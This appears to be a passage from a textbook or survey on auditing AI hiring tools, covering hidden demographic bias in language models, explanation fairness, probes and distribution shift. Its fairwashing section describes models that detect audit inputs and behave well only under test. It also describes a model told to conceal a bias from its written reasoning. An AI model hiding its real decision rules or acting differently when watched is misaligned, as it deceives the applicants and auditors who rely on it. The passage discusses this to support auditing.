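Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. If the model had a 12-point race gap and an equally large sex gap, and the edit closed both entirely by raising the lower rates, the average rate would rise by about 12 points. An edit that moved everyone to the middle should raise it much less. The average actually rose by 13.5 points, so the edit apparently also made the model more lenient in general. An employer who used the edited model would have to reset the selection standard.

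The method requires access to the model's weights, so employers who rent a commercial model can't use it. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, and all the CVs came from one field, so a later audit would need to test whether the fix works on new kinds of data. Still, changing the race and sex directions changed the decisions, which is good evidence that those directions carried much of the bias. The researchers also tried to predict from sparse autoencoder features which models would become biased. They saw a suggestive pattern in a small sample, but could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

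### Whether developers wanted this

The direction of the bias has led to disagreement about what the experiment shows. Karvonen and Marks treat the bias as a failure in an area where developers have worked hard. Critics reply that most public pressure on AI companies concerns discrimination against women and minorities, so a model that slightly favours these groups and never mentions it would help protect a company's reputation, whether or not anyone planned it. If so, the model's failure to mention the bias is weaker evidence that models conceal behaviour their developers have tried to prevent.

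Defenders of the paper's reading point out that many countries forbid employers to discriminate in either direction, so the companies' customers need a model with no gap. They suspect the gap is an unintended result of training. Educated people who write online tend to lean left, and a model trained to write like them and to be harmless may absorb some of their attitudes. A related guess is that developers expected a bias in favour of White men and overcorrected.

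The models may instead have been imitating how they expected a screener at Meta to behave. Karvonen and Marks tested part of this idea by deleting all the diversity language from Meta's description, and separately by replacing Meta with the defence-software company Palantir and setting the job in Texas. The bias persisted in both cases.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points, more than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment on American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The results for sex changed in a similar way, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or sex. This pattern fits overcorrection followed by some movement back towards neutral. But only one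 model dates from 2023, and the data can't show whether anyone intended the changes. The prompts also named the employer without describing its culture, so a model with no gap here might still show one with fuller prompts like those that produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

The dispute matters less to an employer than to a researcher who studies concealment. Two of the four anti-bias instructions explicitly forbade favouring disadvantaged groups, and gaps remained on average across the four. The models were therefore not reliably doing what the employer asked, whatever their developers wanted. Small biases also remain in newer products. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found them in JEV, a model for recruitment decisions, particularly when names were the cue.

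### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

A name-swap test finds only the bias that somebody thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads about 30 example applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes attributes that might affect them.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. Another model discards attributes whose edits also change something else (42% of them).
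3. The model under study decides on both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean one way. The threshold becomes stricter as the number of attributes grows.
4. A further model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. If more than 30% of it cites the attribute as a reason, the system drops the attribute, because the bias is no longer hidden.

The researchers used this method to test seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The hidden effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 points. Five models favoured women, and five favoured applicants whose applications suggested they were Black. These effects are smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, who had also found less bias when models reasoned in writing.

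The system also found biases that nobody had listed. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description didn't ask for any language. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher when a sentence suggested that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications, with and without such a sentence, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

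A model can get a clean result and still be biased, because the system drops any bias disclosed in the model's output. Grok 4.1 Fast had few hidden biases, partly because its output often included speculation about applicants' race. An employer who wants equal treatment should therefore check the list of dropped attributes. The search also misses any attribute that the first model doesn't propose. Some of the preferences it finds may be legitimate, since a bank might have reasons to prefer a carefully written application. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgment to the user.

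### Choosing among chains of thought

If a model writes 32 chains of thought about an applicant and some of them rely on stereotypes, the employer could give those less weight. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small model to do this. They collected 255,000 reasoning steps from answers to questions designed to tempt models into stereotyping, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased. It agreed with human labels 75% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88% of the time. The trained model scores every step, and the average over a chain is its fairness score $r_k$. The final answer is a weighted vote, with weights

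$$w_k=\frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

A lower $\tau$ gives more weight to the chains with higher fairness scores. In one example, two chains assessed the same defendant's risk of reoffending. The first disregarded race and scored 0.931, while the second cited it as a risk factor and scored 0.699. With $\tau=0.2$, the first chain gets about 3.2 times as much weight as the second.

On data about American defendants, this vote reduced the gap in false alarms between Black and White people by 25 to 75% without losing accuracy. It also narrowed gaps in moderating online comments and in guessing people's occupations from their biographies, a task only loosely similar to screening CVs. When a model from another family wrote the reasoning, the combined measure improved, but the gap among defendants who did reoffend was wider than under an ordinary majority vote.

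The score also doesn't reflect what each step does in the argument. In another case, one chain mentioned a racial stereotype but its decision rested on other grounds, while a second used race in its final assessment. They scored 0.7443 and 0.7450, so they counted almost equally in the vote.

A harder problem for hiring is that the method works only if the bias is visible in the reasoning. The reasoning that Karvonen and Marks examined never mentioned race or sex, so a model that looks for stereotypes would have had little to penalize. The method might still help if the reasoning about some applicants were recognizably harsher, but nobody has shown that it can detect a difference between the Williams and Baker justifications.

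Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, also act on the reasoning, using an idea from causal inference called front-door adjustment. It estimates a cause's effect through an intermediate step when a hidden factor distorts the direct comparison. Here the question $Q$ leads to a chain of thought $C$, which leads to the answer $A$, and the hidden factor is the prejudice a model absorbed in training:

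$$P(A\mid do(Q))=\sum_c P(c\mid Q)\sum_q P(A\mid c,q)\,P(q)$$

The notation $do(Q)$ means setting the question deliberately. The method samples several chains of reasoning and groups similar ones into clusters. For each cluster, it shows the model examples of similar flawed reasoning with corrections, then asks the question again. It combines the results into a final answer, giving more weight to larger clusters.

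Accuracy with a GPT-4o model rose from 65.5% to 99% on questions about age from one bias benchmark. Many of these questions give too little information to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The corrected examples came from the same benchmark, so they may partly have taught the model when to choose that option. Learning this may not make a hiring tool fairer, because the tool has to choose between "interview" and "reject".

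The formula also assumes that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If the name on a CV affects the answer directly, correcting the reasoning won't remove that effect.

### Explanations that hide the rule

A dishonest company could use explanations to hide unfair treatment. Aïvodji and colleagues described this in 2019 and called it fairwashing. Suppose a tool rejects every applicant with a career gap of over a year. The company could search thousands of simple rules for one that mentions only software and certificates but happens to match, say, 94 of the tool's last 100 decisions, then publish that rule as the explanation. An auditor who checked the rule against past decisions would find it accurate.

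A year later Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP. Both methods rely on altered inputs that often look unlike any real application. The researchers built a model that detected these inputs and followed a harmless rule on them, while discriminating on real cases. The explanations therefore pointed to the harmless rule. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts a later proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the decisions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

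These attacks involved conventional classifiers. Concealment is much easier with a language model, because the model writes a respectable-sounding reason by itself. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), GPT-3.5 chooses between two candidates and gives reasons unrelated to gender, but it no longer prefers the same candidate when the candidates' genders are changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B to favour or penalize certain loan applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. Their system detected 34 of 40 such hidden biases and correctly identified the direction of all 34. It missed the other six because ordinary financial reasoning contained related words, which the system wrongly counted as disclosing the bias.

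That is encouraging for auditors, though Gemma was following a simple instruction and not checking for an audit. A tool built on Slack and colleagues' principle could behave well whenever it detected a test. It could easily detect CVs with half their sentences deleted, but a complete CV with a different name looks like any other application. Auditors who don't trust the vendor therefore have a good reason to prefer name swaps.

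### Worse explanations for some applicants

An honest explanation can also be less accurate for one group than for another. In 2022 Balagopalan and colleagues studied simple models that explain a complex model by imitating it. They used data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice, and found that the imitations were significantly less accurate for some groups.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports a similar test on language models. A conventional classifier made each decision, SHAP identified the three most important factors, and a language model turned these into a letter for the person affected. The researchers compared the letters of five models with the SHAP results for 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education.

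In the employment data, GPT-4o-mini described the direction of the most important factor correctly for 70% of men but only 37% of women. The classifier counted one to five years of experience in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that more experience is better. Women were more likely than men to have one to five years of experience (53% against 26%), so more of their letters were wrong. These letters could have led women to try to fix something that had helped them.

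The same error affected younger employees. To check whether age was the cause, the researchers relabelled young employees as older and changed nothing else. Accuracy hardly moved, from 34% to 32%. The model was making the same mistake for everyone with that work history, so hiding sex and age from it didn't help. The share of women's details it stated correctly even fell, from 96% to 84%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had no such gaps in accuracy, but the outputs of better models differed between groups in other ways. In letters about law school admission, Claude assured 38% of non-White applicants and 12% of White ones that race had played no role. Relabelling the non-White applicants as White lowered the share of them who got this assurance to 10%. The letters had a limit of 250 words, so the assurance took the place of useful content. Non-White applicants' letters covered 15% of the less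 important factors when the model was given their race, and 28% when it wasn't.

These results concern letters about another system's decisions, and they use SHAP scores as ground truth despite the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. A model that explains its own verdict is harder to test. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) compares such explanations for length, tone, hedging, vocabulary and how they vary with the decision, but offers only a rough indicator of faithfulness. For the payroll tool, the employer could take the stated reason for each of several hundred rejections, change that factor in the CV, and compare how often the verdict changes for men and for women.

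### Does explainability make decisions fairer?

Many researchers have claimed that explainability helps make models fairer. In a 2024 survey, Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 papers and sorted their claims about the fairness benefits of explainability into seven types. They found that the claims were often vague, lacked a moral argument for the kind of fairness involved, or exceeded what the methods could do. They want anyone who makes such a claim to specify the method, the kind of fairness and the people who benefit.

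The hiring experiments mostly support that criticism. An auditor would have found nothing wrong in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about the 63 flipped CVs, but would have found the bias by counting interviews. Written reasons expose some influences, as Grok's did, but the absence of an influence from the reasons is poor evidence that a tool is fair. The most successful repair came from interpretability research, but it worked by changing the model and did not give applicants a better explanation of their rejections.

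Explanations are more useful once the real decisions show a disparity between groups. Suppose the payroll tool selects fewer women than men for interview, yet swapping the names on CVs makes no difference. Attribution might then point to career gaps, and editing those gaps out of the CVs could confirm that they cause most of the shortfall. The employer could then debate whether fourteen months out of work is a good reason to reject a payroll clerk.

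## Explanations when the data change

So far the screening tool has screened British CVs. Suppose the employer opens an office in Pune, India, and uses the same tool to recruit payroll clerks. The inputs change, because the CVs list different colleges and certificates and use different date formats. The relation between a CV and the right answer may change too. Many Indian graduates spend a year or more preparing for civil-service exams, so a fourteen-month gap may be a weaker sign that someone is out of practice. In either country, the model can also change if the provider replaces it under the same product name.

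Let $x$ be the CV, $y$ whether the applicant would do the job well, and $f$ the model. The move can change $p(x)$, the mix of CVs, and $p(y\mid x)$, how likely an applicant with a given CV is to do the job well. The update changes $f$.

An explanation that passed its tests in Britain can fail in a different way in each case. After an update, it describes a model that nobody uses any more. With new inputs, the model may rely on parts of the CV that hardly mattered before. If only the relation between inputs and outcome changes, the explanation is still faithful to the model, but the reason it gives is no longer a good reason for the decision.

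### Finding a shortcut before the move

A tool that relies on the name of a local college could pass every test in Britain and fail in Pune. An explanation might reveal that reliance before the tool is used there. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students, 12 named snow as a possible cue before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did so afterwards.

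Snow, however, is easy to see and suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts that the tester had not been told to look for. They planted them in the training pictures of networks that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of the answers to that class. In the comparison networks, it switched under 10%.

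When a picture contained the tag, heat maps from networks that relied on the tag highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between these maps and a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from networks that ignored the tag also partly highlighted it (0.46 to 0.61), so a tester could easily have raised a false alarm. None of the heat-map methods reliably exposed the blur.

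A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps then give no useful warning. By their own measure, however, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two kinds of network (0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays), though the differences didn't point to a hospital tag.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw explanations, but had no warning about shortcuts, doubted it without rejecting it, with a median of 3. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had been warned about shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the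 user supplies.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replacing the human tester with a second network. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, on pictures of simple shapes. The second network learned to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations alone. When the shortcut was a small square in the corner, it was right about 80% of the time from heat maps and 89% from lists of influential training examples, on networks it had never seen. The explanations therefore contained information that people often can't see. But the second network was trained on examples of networks with the same shortcut, so somebody had to know about the shortcut in advance, and an employer who knew about it could test for it directly.

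A college name in a CV is more like the tag than the blur, because it is a visible word that can get a high attribution score. The auditor still has to recognize it as a shortcut rather than a sign of good training. A preference for a certain layout or turn of phrase would be harder to notice. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues seems more promising here, because it generates a long list of possible shortcuts and tests each one by editing applications.

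### Deleting the features that shouldn't matter

Once someone has found a shortcut, they may be able to remove it. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

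1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person read what activates each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the job.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier a little more on the same data.

The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and the first step found 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

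| | Right about profession | Matches gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deleting and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the middle column, 50% means the answers contain no information about gender. SHIFT used no balanced data but nearly matched a classifier trained on it. Switching off individual neurons was less effective. The classifier reached only 75.5% accuracy, even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to switch off.

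Marks and colleagues say the method works even if nobody knows the shortcut beforehand. But their judgments of the 67 features were not a blind test of that claim, because they had built the data around gender themselves. A later method, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), got similar or slightly better accuracy on the biographies with fewer features and much less computing time.

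Sparse features don't generalize better by themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares probes trained on such features with ordinary probes on eight shifted datasets, including some translated into another language and others with altered names or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The ordinary probes generally did better. This is compatible with the SHIFT results, because in SHIFT a person judged which signals should count, which the training data didn't show, and the features only made it possible to act on that judgment.

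### Probes on unfamiliar data

An auditor might train a probe on British CVs to detect when the model's verdict is unreliable, then use it on CVs in Pune. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes for this kind of task and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. The scores below are for one of the best simple probes, which reads a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

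| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A range of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the answer's probability | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the model's own output probability, which needs no training, beat this probe on all but familiar data. Choices that made little difference on familiar data had large effects on unfamiliar data. A probe on the top layer scored 0.54 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but −0.12 when trained on a single other dataset for the same task.

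Probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still work, so the activations still contain information about reliability but encode it differently when the data change. Part of the measured loss also depends on how the answers are graded. In the hardest setting, the middle-layer probe kept 66% of its score on short answers when a language model graded them, compared with 51% under an automatic measure of factual consistency.

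*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studies a case closer to that of a screener used abroad. Its probes estimated language learners' proficiency from their essays but did not generalize to essays from other collections. The data can also change without a move to a new country. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

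Even a change of setting can make a probe less reliable. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests whether a model's activations before it answers can predict whether it will succeed. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at high effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64 and a small nonlinear network had 0.76, so the activations still held some signal that the linear probe missed. An employer who raises the reasoning effort, or whose provider raises it without notice, should therefore retest the probe.

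One proposed remedy is to read only the part of the activation that controls the answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use patching to find a small set of directions that carry the model's answer from one run into another. They use these directions to predict whether the model is right. In one test, the model had to judge whether an item's price lay between two limits, and the researchers then replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. Across five tasks, their best method improved the average AUROC on unfamiliar inputs by 13.84% over earlier methods.

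*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests the idea on models that judge their own programs. The probe predicted whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program's correctness was right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed, while the AUROC of a probe on six causally chosen directions fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. Six random directions did much worse, so the small number of directions doesn't explain the smaller drop.

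For gpt-oss-20b, the causal probe had no clear advantage. At some layers, swapping the chosen directions changed the verdict as intended over 90% of the time, but the same directions were almost useless for predicting whether the verdict was right.

The remedy also didn't help when the tasks changed from algorithm puzzles to practical work with software libraries. Both of Qwen3-Coder's probes fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Even where the causal probe did well, it mostly recognized problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. It was much weaker at telling right verdicts from wrong ones on the same problem (0.62). For the payroll tool, that would be like knowing that applicants for one job are hard to judge without knowing which of them the model has misjudged.

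### Chains of thought outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on letter puzzles so that they would know exactly what the models had seen in training. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. The chain of thought is the string after each step. Models solved every puzzle of a familiar kind, but only 0.01% of those that combined familiar operations in a new way. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to make the string four letters long.

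The most relevant result for explanation is that a model could get the steps right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. In the new combinations, the written steps were always right but the final answers were almost always wrong. When a model had practised the operations in one order and the puzzle required the other, it wrote the steps in the wrong order but always got the right answer, because the order makes no difference to the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way).

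In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is far too small to support conclusions about real reasoning models. He also argues that the puzzles require computation rather than reasoning, since they offer no alternatives to weigh and no occasion to write "wait" and change course. Finally, he objects that the paper never compares the models with people, who also tend to reason badly outside their own field.

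In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues partly addressed the objection about size. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned existing ones with 8 and 14 billion, and found similar trends. But they tested the larger models on the same letter puzzles, so the objection about the task stands. They also found that new examples making up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data were enough for a model to learn a new combination quickly.

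The paper's theory is weaker support than it looks. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the training and test data, $B$ the largest possible loss and $n$ the number of training examples, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is an upper bound on the error, so a model won't necessarily fail when $\Delta$ is large. The work is therefore poor evidence about how well today's large models solve unfamiliar problems, and it explicitly leaves out changes of language and culture, which the move to Pune involves. But it gives the employer a reason not to assume that a chain of thought is equally faithful in both offices. The test that Jia and Mu used, corrupting one step and letting the model continue, would be easy to repeat on CVs from Pune.

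### Deleted words are unfamiliar data too

Many tests of explanations create their own distribution shift. For example, deleting the highlighted words from a CV can leave a phrase such as "Worked as from 2014 to", which hardly any applicant would write. Comparing the result with random deletions only partly solves this problem, because some deletions disrupt a text more than others.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, a test that retrains the model. It removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test picture, then trains a new network on the damaged pictures. Because this network has learned from such pictures, a fall in accuracy should mean that useful information has been removed. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with 90% of the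 pixels removed at random still got about 63% right, compared with about 77% for intact pictures.

ROAR needs new training runs for each attribution method and each share of pixels removed, which makes it impractical for a large language model. It also tests a new model instead of the one in use. Suppose a CV mentions the career gap twice and the original model relies on the first mention. A model retrained without that mention can learn to use the second, and its accuracy may not fall. ROAR would then give a correct explanation of the original model a bad score.

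Realistic replacement keeps the original model. Software fills the hole with plausible content, and the auditor averages over several fillings, much as Shilpika and colleagues average over possible tokens. This takes more runs, and the filling can restore the removed information. If the surrounding text says that the applicant "wants to return to work", a good language model will probably write another career gap into the hole. It may also add something new, such as a prestigious employer, and the measured effect will then include that employer's effect.

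Hase, Xie and Bansal suggested a compromise in 2021, which is to include damaged inputs in the model's ordinary training so that it has already been trained on such inputs when it is tested. Only someone who trains the model can do this, and it may change how the model handles intact inputs. For a single CV, the best option for an employer with text-only access is to edit the text by hand, extending the last job by fourteen months so that the CV still reads naturally.

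### Watching the attributions

Correct answers for Pune will come late or not at all, but the employer can compare attributions straight away. For each part $j$ of a CV, it averages the size of the attribution scores over $n$ applications:

$$A_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|$$

Here are invented results, in log-odds of an interview:

| Part of the CV | Britain | Pune, first month |
|---|---|---|
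| Payroll experience | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Payroll certificate | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Career gap | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Hobbies | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Amazon's SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning service, turns such a comparison into an alarm. It ranks the parts by their new scores and checks how well that ranking fits the old ones:

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_i a_{\text{new}(i)}/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a_{\text{old}(i)}/\log_2(i+1)}$$

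All the $a$ values are the old British scores. The top line adds them up in the new order, and the bottom line in the old order. The result is 1 if the ranking hasn't changed, and the service raises an alert if the result is below 0.90. In this example it is 0.81, so the employer gets an alert in the first month.

The alert can occur even if the model treats all applicants the same way. Suppose that a gap lowers the log-odds of an interview by 1.5 in both countries, but 10% of British applicants and a third of applicants in Pune have one. That difference alone accounts for the rise from 0.15 to 0.50. The employer should therefore also compare the scores among CVs with a gap.

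To detect a silent update, a fixed set of old CVs should be rerun every week. Because the inputs are the same, any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the model or its settings. Suppose an update raises the penalty for a gap from 1.5 to 2.5. The average for British CVs rises from 0.15 to 0.25, but the ranking stays the same and the NDCG stays at exactly 1. An alarm based only on ranks would miss this update, even though it made the tool much harsher on people with gaps.

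Monitoring the CVs themselves would pick up differences that don't matter, such as the format of the phone number, which differs between every CV from Pune and a British one. The interview rate can stay the same when two changes cancel out, so monitoring it could miss both. Mougan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones and found that it could detect shifts better than methods that compare inputs or predictions. They used conventional models on tables of data, where attributions take little compute. With a language model and 32 shortened versions of each CV, attributions for 200 applications take 6,400 runs.

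Attributions don't tell the employer how many verdicts are wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a way to estimate this without correct answers. The developer fine-tunes several versions of a model and measures how often pairs of them agree on old and new data. For many shifts, agreement and accuracy follow the same straight line after a transformation:

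$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old})+b$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In another invented example, one pair of screening models agrees on 90% of British CVs and 80% of those from Pune, and another pair agrees on 80% and 69% respectively. These two points give $a=0.79$ and $b=-0.17$. If one of the models is 85% accurate in Britain, the line predicts about 74% in Pune. In practice the developer needs more pairs to check that the points lie on a line.

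The versions must make different mistakes. Starting each one with a randomly set final layer achieved this, while shuffling the training data mostly didn't. For questions about Amazon reviews, the estimates were off by 3.6% of the true score, compared with 24.4% for a method based on the models' confidence. The confidence method did better on a newly collected set of ImageNet pictures, with an error of 3.0% compared with 8.4%. On tissue slides from different hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so the user can at least tell not to trust the estimate. The agreement method was also unreliable for models without fine-tuning, so it won't help an employer who only prompts a commercial model.

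Agreement between models therefore estimates the size of the problem, and attributions suggest where to look for it. Neither can detect a change in what a CV implies about an applicant. If career gaps stop predicting poor work but the CVs and the models stay the same, the attributions and the agreement also stay the same. Detecting that change requires correct answers to compare with the models' outputs. A panel of recruiters who know the Pune job market could grade 100 of the CVs, which would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 74% to within about 9 percentage points.

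### Training on human reasons

Instead of waiting for a shortcut to fail, a developer can try to train the model on the right reasons. Recruiters mark the parts of each CV that should or shouldn't count, and training penalizes the model for using the wrong ones. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez gave an early version of this in 2017:

$$\mathcal L=-\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_i m_i\left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

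Here $m_i$ is 1 for a part that people marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the second term penalizes the model when irrelevant parts affect its output. In one experiment, each picture of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without the penalty did badly on the test pictures, and adding the penalty restored most of the lost accuracy.

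That shortcut was artificial, and the marks identified it exactly. The evidence on ordinary text is more mixed. In 2022, Joshi and colleagues trained language models to give high attribution to words people had marked as important, on two tasks and six datasets. This hardly changed accuracy on familiar data but improved it considerably on unfamiliar data, even when people had marked only a few examples. That year, Ross, Peters and Marasović trained models to write out human-style reasons along with their answers. This could make the models less dependent on shortcuts when training data was scarce, but tended to make them more dependent when it was plentiful.

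Even if accuracy improves, the human reasons may not be the cause. In 2020, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan studied systems that answer questions about pictures. Training these systems on the regions people look at had produced impressive gains on shifted data, but training them on random regions produced similar gains. The extra training term had apparently only made the systems rely less on the wording of the question. A developer who tries this on the payroll tool should therefore train a second version on randomly chosen marks and compare the two on CVs from Pune.

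All these experiments used models much smaller than today's, and none involved hiring. The marks may also be wrong for the new office. If British recruiters mark a fourteen-month gap as a good reason to reject someone, training on that mark will make the model rely on the gap more, including for applicants in Pune who spent those months studying for an exam.

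## Auditing explanation, uncertainty, fairness and shift together

A vendor could give the employer four reports showing that the payroll tool's stated reasons pass an editing test, its confidence matches its accuracy, swapping names doesn't change the interview rate, and its accuracy holds up in Pune. All four reports could be correct and the tool could still treat some applicants badly, because an average over all applicants can hide a group for which several of these properties fail. The properties also belong to the same model, so a change that improves one can make another worse.

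*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) considers every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty, and cites published examples in which improving either one harms the other. For instance, adding noise during training to protect people's data can make explanations of the model less faithful. Cresswell looked only for harmful interactions, so the examples show that these are easy to find but don't measure how often they occur. Interactions can also be beneficial, as in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), where training safety filters to be less sensitive to wording also cut their calibration error by up to 40%, although this was not a goal of the training.

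### When the model passes on hard cases

A common way to handle uncertainty is to let the model answer only when it is confident and send the other cases to a person. Researchers call this abstention. Here is what it might do to two groups of 100 applicants each (invented figures):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model answers everyone | 90% | 80% |
| Share it answers when it may abstain | 90% | 60% |
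| Accuracy of those answers | 95% | 82% |
| Accuracy it would have had on the rest | 45% | 77% |

Overall accuracy rises from 85% to about 90%, but the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 13, and four times as many people in group B as in group A wait for someone to read their CV. The last row shows why. When the model is unsure about someone in group A, it is wrong more often than right, so a second look is worthwhile. In group B, it would have been right about 77% of the people it passed on, only slightly less than the 82% for those it answered. Its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right about people in group B, so the group gains little accuracy even though it includes most of the people who wait.

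*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text on which models tend to learn shortcuts. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was surest about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On photos of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model answered fewer cases.

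Those models are small and old, and the datasets were chosen because they contain shortcuts. For current commercial models, the best evidence concerns differences between languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial interfaces, with a confidence threshold of 0.9. Even among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests by itself and 27% of the Javanese ones. The harm is mostly the wait when a request falls below the threshold, since requests that cleared it were rarely wrong in any language. An auditor who looked only at calibration would have missed this disparity on gpt-6-luna, whose calibration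 error in every other language was within 1.8 points of its error in English.

Abstention rates don't always differ between groups this way. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict pupils' answers abstained at similar rates for every gender (19 to 22% of cases), but more often for older pupils than for younger ones.

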